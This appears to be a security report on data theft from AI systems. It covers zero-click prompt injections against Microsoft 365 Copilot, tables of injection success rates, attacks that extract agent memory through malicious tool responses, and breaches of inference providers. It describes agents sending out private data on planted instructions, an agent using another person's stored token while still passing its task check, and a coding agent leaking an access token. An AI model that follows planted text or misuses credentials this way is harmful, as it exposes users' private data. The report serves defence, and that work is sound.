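Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on June 11. Customers had nothing to install. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that anyone exploited it maliciously. Microsoft said attackers had not accessed customers' data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Outsiders cannot easily check that statement, because the attack gave victims little to notice and Microsoft holds the service's logs.

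Reddy and Gujral overstate the case when they call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection to cause concrete data theft from a working AI product. The only known thefts were researchers' demonstrations, and Willison wrote at the time that similar attacks had already appeared in a dozen products.

### Copilot in 2026

On December 3, 2026, Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. Simonovich works at Cato Networks, which bought Aim Security in September 2025. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, explains that all three attacks began with an unread email but used different channels:

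| How the data left | Vulnerability | Date of Microsoft's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot ran code that sent the data directly to an outside server | CVE-2026-78501 | September 17 |
| Copilot saved a document containing a link with the data in it, and Microsoft's background software later processed the document | CVE-2026-124132 | November 11 |
| Copilot put the data in an image address, which Microsoft's Bing service fetched | CVE-2026-124115 | November 15 |

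The image attack closely resembles EchoLeak, except that Bing forwarded the request rather than Teams. Microsoft had closed one route through its own services but left a similar one open. The document attack would have got past a filter that checked only the displayed answer, because the data left later through a file. In the code attack, Copilot ran the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) notes that Microsoft's documentation described the sandbox as unable to send traffic out.

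Microsoft's protections against planted instructions stopped none of the three. Cato reported the flaws between July 29 and August 20, so the image attack remained possible for at least 87 days after Microsoft learned of it. Cato knows of no criminals who have exploited the flaws. According to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), Cato used AI agents to probe Copilot for weaknesses and refine the attacks. Thieves could use agents in the same way.

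In June 2026, Microsoft also confirmed a flaw called SearchLeak, CVE-2026-42824, which it rated critical. The Next Web reports that the security company Varonis found a way to steal emails, calendar entries and indexed files after a victim clicked one link to a genuine microsoft.com address. The instructions were in the link, so removing outside emails from the index would not have prevented the attack.

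### How often models follow planted instructions

Model developers now publish test results for prompt injection, but the figures mean little without the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers a test by the security company Gray Swan, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers OpenAI's August 2026 results.

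| Model | Setting | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same | Up to 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | Up to 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no added safeguards | Up to 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test | Up to 15 | 5.5% |
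| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test | Up to 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests of instructions in emails, files and other content | 1 (average) | 3.77% |

Repeated attempts help an attacker, but less than the success rate of a single attempt suggests. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 20 would succeed 98% of the time (1 − 0.822²⁰ ≈ 0.98). In the test, at least one of 200 attempts succeeded only 78.6% of the time, so some situations must be much harder to attack than others.

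A thief can also target many companies once each rather than one company repeatedly. At GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in the tests, one email to each of 1,000 companies would succeed at about 38 of them, assuming every assistant retrieved the email, had an open channel for sending data out and behaved like the tested model. TechRepublic cautions that OpenAI's percentages do not give the probability of a real breach.

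A test in which no attack succeeds does not prove that a model is immune. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. Even if 2.3% of such scenarios were vulnerable, a sample of 129 would contain none about 5% of the time.

The result also depends on the attacks used. In February, attacks on Opus 4.6 in coding had a 0% success rate. Digital Applied (2026) reports a June test of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker learns from earlier failures. With 200 attempts per scenario, the success rate was 2.09% against the newer Opus 4.8 and 0.41% against Claude Fable 5. The June attacks were probably stronger, since a newer model is unlikely to have become easier to fool.

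These results show that newer models resist planted instructions better than older ones in the same test, and that the setting can affect resistance more than the model does. None of the tests measured theft from a company's document assistant.

### Training and filtering

Training a model to ignore planted instructions and filtering its input both appeal to vendors because the assistant keeps all its functions. But the safeguards on Opus 4.6 lowered the success of repeated attacks by only about a quarter, and Microsoft's classifier missed EchoLeak and all three ReLeak attacks. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

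Planted instructions are especially hard to filter out of business email because genuine emails are also full of requests. An auditor may well ask the purchasing manager to compile project files, and the EchoLeak email was worded similarly. A stricter filter would catch more attacks but also hide some legitimate emails from the assistant.

Developers can also mark outside text so that the model can recognise it. Reddy and Gujral suggest wrapping such text in tags and instructing the model never to follow commands inside them. Microsoft uses a related technique called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Marking barely limits what the assistant can do. The model still processes the marked text, and nothing outside the model forces it to ignore commands inside the tags, although Reddy and Gujral describe marking as a hard separation. Like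 training, marking therefore reduces the risk by making the model less likely to follow the text.

### Removing one of the conditions

A company can instead design the system so that the model never has access to private data, untrusted text and an outgoing channel at the same time. This can prevent data theft even when the model follows the planted instructions, but it removes functions that people use.

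Excluding outside text is the most direct approach. Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts. With outside emails excluded, the purchasing manager could no longer ask Copilot what the Rotterdam supplier wrote last week. Outside text can still get in when a colleague forwards an email or when the company stores a contract the supplier drafted with its own files.

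Information-flow control lets an assistant read outside text but restricts what it can do afterwards. Software outside the model labels each piece of data by its source and sensitivity, and applies the same labels to anything derived from it. A rule might block the assistant from sending private data outside the company once its prompt contains outside text. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft developed such a system, FIDES, to prevent indirect prompt injection deterministically, meaning through fixed rules instead of the model's judgement.

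The guarantee depends on correct labels. If someone files a supplier's document as internal, the software will treat it as trusted. A strict rule also blocks ordinary work. If the manager asks the assistant to read the supplier's email and reply with the agreed price, the task needs private data, outside text and an outgoing message, so the software can't distinguish it from a theft by the labels alone.

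Blocking the channels through which an assistant can send data is easier to test than detecting malicious instructions, because a company can list those channels but not every possible wording of an instruction. The application can remove outside links and images from answers, and the operator can turn off web access, but users then lose web search, remote images and clickable references to outside sources. The application can still link to company documents if it creates the links itself from the search results, so that the model never writes an address.

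The Copilot attacks show that a block can easily leave gaps. A list of approved sites gives little protection if one of them forwards requests elsewhere, even if the vendor owns it. Operators also have to check each new feature, since file creation and code execution gave Copilot channels that a link filter does not cover. Reddy and Gujral report that after EchoLeak, Microsoft began removing embedded images and the overlooked link format from content arriving from outside. ReLeak still got data out through an image.

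Requiring confirmation keeps a channel available but lets the employee stop each use of it. For example, the assistant can show the employee the recipient and full text of an email before sending it. This suits occasional, deliberate actions. Requiring confirmation only for outgoing messages would not have stopped ReLeak, because the attacks used images, saved files and code, and the victim did not have to approve anything.

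Requiring confirmation for every web request would close that gap but interrupt people constantly, and those who see dozens of approval requests a day may approve them without reading. An agent that works overnight would have to wait until morning for approval. An operator can reduce the interruptions by asking only when the prompt contains outside text and the data is going to a new destination. The approval request must show the exact data being sent, because an employee who sees only "load image" cannot tell that the address contains a contract price.

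## Extracting what an agent remembers

Planted text can also make an assistant send out its agent memory, the records it keeps of past sessions. If several people share one memory, an ordinary user may be able to extract records of other people's sessions just by asking questions.

### How an agent fills and uses its memory

Agent memory works much like document retrieval, except that the agent writes the documents itself. After an exchange, the agent or a background process decides what to keep, which may be the whole exchange, a one-line fact about the user, or a summary of several conversations. The software usually stores this record under a user ID and may later merge it with others. If the record is retrieved for a new request, it can affect both the answer and anything the agent sends to outside tools. The new exchange may then become another record.

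Users rarely choose what an agent remembers, whereas a company decides which documents to index. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memories from ChatGPT users who had donated their data. Only 4% followed a recognisable request to remember something. Of all the memories, 28% contained personal data as EU law defines it, and 7% contained especially sensitive data, most often about health.

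*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found a similar pattern in the histories of 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. ChatGPT had saved over 95% of the memories automatically. It had also turned passing remarks about symptoms into lasting statements about a person's condition. Both studies identified requests to save a memory by words such as "remember", so they may have missed requests that users phrased differently.

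The list of memories that a user can inspect may be incomplete. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) posed as two invented people, each with 83 personal details, in conversations with five assistants. ChatGPT stored 81% of the details without being asked, and Claude stored 31%. Across the five assistants, asking about each detail directly recovered 21 percentage points more of the details than the visible lists contained.

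### When users share one memory

Some agents pool their records of past tasks so that a task solved for one user can serve as an example for another. In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) developed MEXTRA, an attack that lets an ordinary user extract these records. They tested it on EHRAgent, which writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, and RAP, which shops online. Each agent ran on GPT-4o and held 200 task records.

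As with documents, the attacker has to make the model repeat what it retrieves, but an agent can repeat it only in a form its task allows. If a shopping agent can only search and click, for example, the attacker has to extract the records through one of those actions.

| Agent | Records retrieved per prompt | Attack prompts | Different records retrieved | Records recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
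| EHRAgent | 4 | 30 | 55 | 50 |
| RAP | 3 | 30 | 27 | 26 |

The agents repeated nearly everything they retrieved, but the attack's prompts kept retrieving the same records, which limited how many it extracted. If every record had been equally likely to appear, 30 prompts would have retrieved about 91 different records from EHRAgent and 73 from RAP. The researchers tried each prompt up to three times, so the attack may have taken as many as 90 requests per agent.

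An attacker who knows how the agent measures similarity can choose more varied prompts. With 50 prompts, this led RAP to retrieve 84 different records instead of 35, although the agent did not output all of them.

EHRAgent leaked 31 records when its memory held 50, and 59 when it held 500. Wang and colleagues conclude that a larger memory is riskier, which is true of the total number of records stolen. But the risk to any one person's record was lower with the larger memory, because the share of records leaked fell from 62% to 12%.

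Shared memory can cause harm without an attacker. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) describes agents that used one person's stored password or access token while working for somebody else. This happened mainly when the memory lacked the user's own credential for an app but held another person's, worded as if it belonged to the user. In 29 runs, the agent passed the official test for its task while using the wrong person's token, so an operator who checks only whether tasks succeed would miss the problem.

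*PiSAs* (2026), a set of tests for agents that serve several people, found that adding memory made the agents' work 14 to 25 percentage points more complete. Memory also raised the rate at which information became visible to the wrong people from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy.

### When each user has a separate memory

ChatGPT and Claude tie memories to a user's account, so another customer's question can't retrieve them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this separation would limit MEXTRA. Separating memories by account does not stop indirect prompt injection, in which the agent reads malicious content during the owner's own session.

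In *Isolated but Exposed* (July 2026), Gao, Chen and colleagues consider an attacker who runs an outside tool, such as a weather service, that people have connected to their agents. When an agent calls the tool, the response enters the prompt, and the memory software also uses it as a search query. A malicious response can therefore influence which memories the agent retrieves and get it to include them in its next call to the tool. The access check passes because the memories belong to the person using the agent.

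Agent platforms typically allow only 5 to 20 tool calls per request, which limits how much one request can leak. The attack overcomes this limit by leaving instructions in the agent's memory, so that the agent also calls the tool during later requests on other subjects. The instructions last in short-term memory, which covers the current conversation, until newer messages displace them or the user starts a new conversation. They can last indefinitely in long-term memory.

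The researchers tested the attack on an agent that ran on GPT-5 mini and remembered 200 medical conversations:

| User requests that call the tool | Where the instructions persist | Share of memories extracted |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Nowhere | 80.0% |
| 1 | Current conversation | 14.0% |
| 5 | Current conversation | 25.0% |
| 20 | Current conversation | 47.0% |
| 1, followed by 200 ordinary requests in new sessions | Long-term memory | 76.5% |

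With instructions in long-term memory, one use of the tool did almost as much damage as 200 uses without them. That result depends on later requests resembling the planted record closely enough to retrieve it often. When the requests were less similar to it, the attack extracted 42.0%.

The researchers also built agents on two commercial platforms, Dify and Coze, and filled them with test data. A single use of the tool, followed by new sessions, extracted 34.0% of the memories on Dify and 29.5% on Coze. A victim might notice something wrong, since the agent answered only 61.5% of requests properly in the first test in the table.

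Newer models are also vulnerable to attacks through memory. *Is it my preference?* (2026) reports an attack that leaked private data in 50% to 74% of attempts on six models, including two versions of GPT-5.6. These figures are success rates, so they can't be compared with the shares of memory in the table.

An agent can also reveal memories to the people it writes to. Jarin and colleagues tested whether Gemini would disclose remembered details in emails to outsiders. It did so in 31.9% of cases, although the conversations had not supplied those details. It disclosed 59 of the 83 details at least once, including a home address and a miscarriage.

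Rao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FragFuse* that memory can also undermine access checks that examine each request alone, because a harmless-looking request can draw on something the user stored earlier.

### What a travel assistant would reveal

Suppose Elena uses a travel assistant that saves notes after each conversation. It later retrieves any notes similar enough to the text it is processing.

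| Month | What Elena asks for | What the assistant saves |
|---|---|---|
| January | A hotel without stairs, because she is recovering from knee surgery | Elena has mobility problems |
| March | Flights to Prague that fit an appointment at a fertility clinic | Elena is having fertility treatment in Prague |
| May | Train times to her sister's town, with an email from her sister pasted in | Elena's house will be empty from 3 to 17 August |

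In mid-June, Elena asks for travel insurance. The request is similar to the two health notes, so both enter the prompt, but the note about her house does not. Even if the insurance tool is not malicious, the assistant may send it information about the fertility treatment when the tool needs only her age and travel dates.

A malicious tool can mention empty houses and family visits in its response. The assistant then also retrieves the third note, although Elena asked only about insurance. If the tool also leaves instructions in long-term memory, anything the assistant learns about her in July may leak too.

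If Elena's employer ran the assistant with one memory for all staff, a colleague could retrieve the note about her treatment without a malicious tool, just by asking about trips to Prague once the assistant had saved it.

### Storing less

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reviews defences at each stage of a memory's lifecycle. It also proposes five requirements for a secure memory: authorised writing, traceable origins, retrieval limited to permitted users, the ability to restore an earlier state, and verified deletion. It defines how to test a system against these requirements but does not test one. Several of the researchers work for MemTensor, which develops memory systems, and the survey covers some of the company's products.

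The simplest protection is to save less. Elena's assistant could have noted that she needs a hotel without stairs and left out the surgery. Wang and colleagues suggest removing identifying details before storage, but they did not test this and warn that it could make the records less useful as examples. Filters that look only for identifiers also miss a lot of sensitive information, such as a fertility appointment, which can be more sensitive than a phone number.

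Dash and colleagues tested an earlier intervention, training models to rewrite a user's question so that it asks for the same thing but reveals less about the person. Over 94% of the rewritten questions kept the sensitive information from being linked to the user. However, they measured this with their own imitation of ChatGPT's memory, which only roughly matched the real one.

Software should also distinguish what users say from what they paste. Jarin and colleagues gave the assistants pasted text containing phrases such as "remember this", which an ordinary email might include. The share of details that Copilot stored rose from 40% to 65%.

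Expiry limits how many notes build up. If Elena's assistant deleted notes after 60 days, the attack in mid-June would expose only the one from May. She would have to mention stairs again if her knee still hurt, but the assistant would not keep treating a temporary injury as permanent. Lin and colleagues recommend control over retention but do not measure how much theft expiry prevents. They warn that a system that keeps frequently used records longer may also preserve planted ones.

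### Deleting a memory and its copies

Many assistants let users review and delete memories, but deleted facts may remain elsewhere. Jarin and colleagues deleted everything they could and then asked about each detail again. ChatGPT still gave the right answer 26.7% of the time and Copilot 23.8%, compared with 0.6% for Claude and none for Gemini, although indirect questions got some details from Gemini. Some answers, such as a person's relationship status, could be guesses, but ChatGPT also correctly stated that an invented user had ulcerative colitis.

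Deleting a record from an agent's memory can fail to remove the fact it held, because other records may imply it. *MemLeak* (2026) reports that, in tests, the remaining texts revealed a deleted fact in 18.3% of cases and the remaining images in 12.0%. Searching for images related in meaning to the fact and deleting them too reduced the rate for images to 2.0%.

A system can also record which memories it derived from which conversations, and delete them together. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, which uses encryption to make everything derived from a deleted source unreadable. The cost depends on how much text each memory summarises:

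| Text behind each memory | Derived memories lost after deleting 1% of messages | Question-answering score before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A whole session | 73.0% | 27.8 → 13.8 |
| Four messages | 3.8% | 31.8 → 30.7 |

Small summaries therefore make deletion much less destructive. LinEra's guarantee covers only the links it has recorded, and LinEra can't take back a memory the agent has already sent to an outside tool.

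### Checking origin and use

Information-flow control can cover memories too if the software records where each one came from. For example, it can stop a memory that came from a weather tool from triggering a sensitive action. Lin and colleagues cite systems of this kind, including one that its developer checked with a formal model. The software has to keep the label of origin when it summarises the text. These checks don't make it any harder for a thief to read Elena's genuine notes, which are what the thief wants.

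Checks at retrieval have better experimental support. Lin and colleagues report that in tests with invented users, separate stores, a search filter based on ownership, and an ownership check on the results each blocked leaks between users on their own. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) applies a similar rule to agents. Software outside the model releases a memory only to the agent that wrote it, unless the memory's label permits sharing. In 450 tests where every memory was private, no memory reached the wrong agent.

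An ownership check alone can't stop the malicious weather tool, because the agent works for the memories' owner. Gao and colleagues tested two defences against their attack, which had extracted 80.0% of memories when the user called the tool often. Filtering the tool's responses with a model reduced this to 54.0%, and adding a rule to the system prompt against sending out private data reduced it to 32.5%.

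They propose giving each tool access only to the kinds of memory it needs, but did not test this. A weather tool would receive only a city and a date, so nothing it wrote in its response could extract the note about Elena's treatment. But the platform would have to classify every memory correctly, and some tools need sensitive memories. A hotel-booking tool can't find Elena a suitable room unless the assistant tells it that she can't climb stairs.

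## Break-ins, open databases and stolen keys

Many thieves get prompts, documents and weights by ordinary hacking. They use a stolen password, exploit a flaw in a server's software or find a database that has no login, and they don't need to know how language models work. The victims often don't notice, as the industrial security company Dragos demonstrated in 2026 by sending AI services prompts that contained bait.

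### Bait in two million prompts

From July to November 2026, Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported break-ins at three providers, stolen prompts, and services that kept data despite zero-data-retention settings.

Each prompt contained unique planted secrets, such as a web link or a key to an account on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that the AWS keys worked but opened only empty accounts, which logged every attempt to use the keys. When somebody tried a key, Dragos could look up the prompt it came from and the model, router and privacy setting used for that prompt.

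The earliest of the three break-ins dated from mid-July, and none of the providers knew about theirs until Dragos told them. In the largest, the attacker stole every request from a few short periods in late October, during which Dragos had sent the provider about 200 AWS keys, each in a single request. Some of the stolen keys were in requests that the provider had rejected before any model processed them, so Dragos believes the attacker was copying requests as they entered the provider's system.

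The attackers tried some of the keys within hours. They listed stored files, searched for more passwords and tried to create user accounts so they could return later. Dragos said they had almost certainly also copied real customers' requests, which passed through the same systems (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

### What a used key can prove

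Nobody could plausibly guess an AWS key, so an attempt to use one is strong evidence that somebody obtained it from the prompt. It is weaker evidence of where the leak happened, because a request may pass through several companies that each handle the full text.

Suppose a prompt containing a key goes through router A to provider B, and somebody uses the key the next day. Either company could have leaked it. If keys sent through A to other providers remain unused, but keys sent to B through a different router are used, B is the more likely source. Dragos also mapped the routes themselves. It put an image link in each request, which revealed the address of any system that fetched the image. It also sent slightly faulty requests, because each router adds its own wrapping to the error message it receives from the next. It traced about 2,000 routes this way, several hundred of which included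 a system it could not identify.

The test provides little evidence of who the thief is. Dragos concluded that one attacker was probably responsible at two of the providers, because somebody used keys from both almost immediately, and together, from a single rented server. But a buyer who bought the two sets of keys from different thieves would leave the same trace.

An unused key also doesn't show that a provider is safe. Suppose a provider stores one in every 1,000 prompts for testing, and a thief steals those samples and tries every key in them. If Dragos had sent that provider 200 keys, the chance of detecting the theft would be 18% (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18). With 2,000 keys, it would rise to 86%. A thief who reads the prompts for business secrets and ignores the keys would escape detection.

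Companies can monitor their suppliers the same way, by adding a fake key to some of the prompts they send and treating any use of it as a break-in.

### How prompts get past a zero-retention promise

Some of the prompts leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace for model access, each request goes to the seller with the lowest price. Dragos found that sellers had offered models cheaply, turned on logging and read the prompts that arrived. One person on a home internet connection in France took the passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand on Dragos's test server. A separate router had been forwarding some of its customers' requests to this marketplace without telling them.

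*Dragos* also found that an unnamed Chinese AI developer's systems had opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. They also opened links in prompts sent to American companies that resell the developer's models. American providers opened links too, in one case more than two months after a single request (Cornelißen, 2026).

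An opened link is weaker evidence than a used password, because security software opens links automatically to check for malicious sites. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that MiniMax gave this explanation on November 24. The company said its security system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in its logs and opened some of them, including links from requests marked for zero retention. It has since deleted the stored links and turned the system off on the routes it has identified.

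One incident in the Dragos study clearly involved people. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt, somebody posted the secret link in it to a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link within two minutes. Dragos had told the provider only the link's first eight characters, so the person who posted it must have had a stored copy of the link. KBY Technologies concludes that the full prompt had been stored, but a log of links alone would also explain the post. The people in the chat may have been investigating Dragos's complaint.

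Several companies have acknowledged incidents of their own. The first three descriptions below come from Cornelißen's summary of their notices.

| Company | What happened | Would zero data retention have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An intruder downloaded samples of customers' prompts that the company had stored for testing | Yes, for any request the promise covered |
| Phala | An intruder took over an inference server and could read requests during processing, from October 21 to November 8 | No, because the intruder didn't need stored copies |
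| Novita | A routing error sent some requests to MiniMax's own API, where others may have read or stored them | Only if every company that received the requests kept the same promise |
| MiniMax | Its security system stored links from requests and opened some | No, because some of the requests already had that protection |

Zero data retention therefore helps mainly against the theft of old prompts from a company that keeps its promise not to store them. It also depends on the customer's settings. On OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, opting out of training excludes only the providers that train on prompts. A customer has to choose a separate setting to avoid providers that store them.

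OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) describes the company's response to the Dragos study. OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some because of the findings and others as a precaution. It notified all customers who might be affected and said its own systems had not been breached. It is adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continuously, and it will require validation before an endpoint regains zero-retention status.

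By December 1, OpenRouter had not named the three providers it removed, and neither it nor Dragos has said whether they are the three that attackers broke into. OpenRouter's customers have received a warning, but someone who buys directly from one of those providers can't tell from the announcement that there is a problem. Dragos recommends sending sensitive prompts straight to the company that runs the model. That removes the companies in between, but doesn't protect the prompts if attackers break into the provider itself.

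### Fireworks AI and its customers

Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies and helps them train their own, had two break-ins in October 2026. This timeline combines a notice from Notion (2026), one of the affected customers, with two news reports on Fireworks' own bulletin, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) and *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026).

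| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 6 | Fireworks discovers that someone is using its internal credentials. The attacker has reached keys that a few customers had stored for evaluation jobs |
| October 23–24 | Attackers break into a cloud company that hosts Fireworks' research machines, use it to reach those machines and run their own program there |
| November 2 | Fireworks tells Notion that attackers accessed a small set of its data, which turns out to be artificial test data |
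| November 4 | Notion deletes everything it has stored with Fireworks |
| November 6 | Fireworks tells Notion that the attackers may also have accessed customers' data |
| November 9 | Notion contacts the affected customers, and Fireworks publishes a fuller account |

Fireworks attributed the attack to a financially motivated criminal group. The stolen data included billing addresses, invoices and account balances, but not card numbers, which Fireworks does not store. The attackers also accessed secret keys, parts of datasets and some model weights belonging to a small number of customers.

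林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, calls those weights incomplete, which suggests that parts of the files were missing, while 杨 calls them unfinished, which could mean copies saved partway through training. An unfinished model can still run, but a thief with only part of the files would have to replace the missing layers. In either case, the thieves had reached machines where companies develop models and store the files, so they did not need to hide the weights in a model's answers, as in the smuggling attacks described earlier.

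Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, found that the stolen data included conversations between its users and its AI assistant. The theft affected fewer than 1% of its workspaces. For the vast majority of those workspaces, the conversations had no label showing who wrote them or where they came from. That makes them harder to exploit but not anonymous, since people mention names, clients and projects in what they type. Notion advised affected customers to replace any password or key they had pasted into a chat. Eleven days after the second break-in, Notion decided to delete its data from Fireworks, but that could not protect the conversations the attackers had already copied.

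These conversations leaked even though Fireworks' inference service has zero data retention by default. According to 杨, Fireworks found no evidence that prompts or answers from that service had leaked. Both accounts can be true, because Notion used Fireworks to run open models that answered users' requests and also to classify past conversations for Insights, a feature that shows customers how they use AI. The stolen conversations came from Insights. A company that wants a large batch of text classified usually uploads it as a dataset, which the provider has to store until the work is done, so a zero-retention promise about live requests would probably not cover it. Notion's notice does not mention such a promise. Customers who rely on one need to check whether it covers each feature they use.

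*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes two more customers that traced thefts to Fireworks. Uber had built a cloud environment for Fireworks to use. An attacker logged in to it with Fireworks' valid credentials and read data from drivers' licences without setting off Uber's alerts.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from Cursor's coding agents. Those records contained other credentials that nobody had removed, and the attackers used them to put a tampered copy in place of an extension that Cursor distributes to developers.

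### How thieves sell stolen keys

Fireworks was one of many victims that month. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) listed nine companies that disclosed incidents in October, and added three more by November 3. The attackers all searched for the settings in which applications store their keys, especially keys that give access to AI models, but no single flaw connects the attacks. Fireworks, Zeabur and Lightning AI blamed stolen credentials, OpenCode blamed an old system, and Railway blamed a weakness in the system that builds customers' software. Zeabur is closing down because of its break-in.

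Stolen access to models is easy to sell, and the business is known as LLMjacking. A broker collects stolen keys and gives customers a single address for their prompts. The broker's software forwards each prompt with one of the keys, so the customer pays less than the normal price and the key's owner gets the bill. Some buyers use this access for distillation, and OpenCode and CommandCode said that was the purpose of the attacks on them. Greig reports that Google and its subsidiary Mandiant found fraudulent charges that exceeded $100,000 in a single day at some companies and reached $1 million in total at others. They also found that some groups specialise in stealing keys and pass them to others who sell the access.

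Read and McCarthy, who work for the security company Wiz, followed two keys stolen in one of these break-ins:

1. Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, somebody tested keys from several organisations in one minute, sending a single request with each.
2. For the next few days, a program sent between 14 and 120 requests a day with each key, apparently to check that it still worked.
3. On the fourth day, somebody used one of the keys to find out which models it could reach.
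4. A few hours later, heavy use began. The thieves sent about 800,000 requests in 30 hours, an average of seven per second, and about 90% succeeded.

A company that watches only for a sudden rise in spending would have noticed nothing for four days. The first request was a better warning because it came from a home internet connection, while normal traffic came from the vendor's servers. If the owner had restricted the key to those servers' addresses, these requests would have failed, though the restriction would not stop an intruder working inside the vendor's network. The owner could also have limited the damage by allowing the key to use only one region. The key worked in many regions, so the thieves spread their requests around the world, and AWS rejected only about 6% of them for exceeding its rate limits.

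A stolen key can also expose data if it has permission to read the files or vector stores the company keeps with the provider. Cloud keys often give even broader access. The attackers in the Dragos study used them to switch on models and to look for stored files and more passwords.

Thieves can sometimes find working keys in public data. For *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey (2026) searched every public dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, and found 221,303 working credentials. One of them gave access to 393 GB of personal data covering an estimated 3.7% of the world's population, or roughly 300 million people.

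*Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Together AI's coding agent put an access token in the company's public code, and that the token gave access to a private store of customers' prompts. An intruder downloaded prompts that included five fake credentials planted by security researchers. Cornelißen reports that the intruder searched the prompts for more credentials, so the leak could have led to break-ins at several of Together's customers. The company has since tightened its rules for coding agents and made zero data retention the default for new accounts.

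Buyers of stolen access also take a risk, because the broker's software handles every prompt they send and can keep a copy, as the sellers Dragos caught did. According to Cornelißen, Dragos says that some of the cheap access on reseller marketplaces comes from stolen keys. Customers looking for a low price may therefore be sending private documents to a thief.

### Flaws in serving software

An attacker who finds a flaw in the program that runs a model may not need a key at all. On November 8, 2026, somebody exploited a flaw in the serving program SGLang to run code on a server belonging to NEAR AI, a company that sells private access to models. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) lists what the intruder reached from there:

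- Account details, such as names and email addresses, of about 100 users
- The chat history, settings and logs of 18 AI agents on an older system
- API keys of two customers, which had been left in logs
- Possibly the requests that the server was processing that day, including those in NEAR AI's confidential mode

The confidential mode uses confidential computing, which is meant to stop even the server's operator from reading customers' data. It gave no protection here because the flaw was in the program inside the protected area, and that program has to read a prompt to answer it.

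NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder had taken stored conversations from its chat service. It published this account one day after the break-in, so later findings could change it. The company installed a fix on all its servers and reported the flaw to SGLang's developers. Other companies that use SGLang may be vulnerable to the same attack until they install a fix themselves.

Companies that run their own models don't have to send prompts to a provider, but they must secure the server themselves. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints exposed to the internet. Only 2%, or about 740, asked for a login at the level of the web connection. Some of the others may check a password or key inside the application, so probably fewer than 98% were open to anyone. A stranger who finds an open server can at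 least run the model at the owner's expense. The danger is greater if the server also gives access to saved conversations, documents or a fine-tuned model.

### Open vector databases

A vector database normally sits behind an application that controls what is searched for and what the user sees. If the operator connects the database directly to the internet without requiring a login, anyone can bypass the application and request records directly. If the database also allows users to list its contents, a thief can copy everything in a few steps, usually including the original text, without asking the assistant a long series of questions or inverting embeddings.

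The security company UpGuard surveyed 1,170 instances of Chroma, an open-source vector database, and found that about a third exposed data. Some exposed databases contain only test data or public documents, so the count does not measure how many people were at risk. Individual cases can be serious, however. Orca Security found medical records and unencrypted passwords in open databases.

An open database may also let strangers add or change records. They could then plant instructions for the company's assistant without getting an email past a filter, and might use those instructions to steal information from systems that were never exposed to the internet.

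Requiring a login prevents the simplest thefts, but the database software can also have flaws. HiddenLayer, another security company, reported a vulnerability in Chroma in 2026. An operator can reduce both risks by putting the database on a private network that accepts connections only from the application. An attacker then has to break into the application or another machine on that network before exploiting a missing password or an unpatched flaw in the database.

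## Permission checks, tenant isolation and confidential computing

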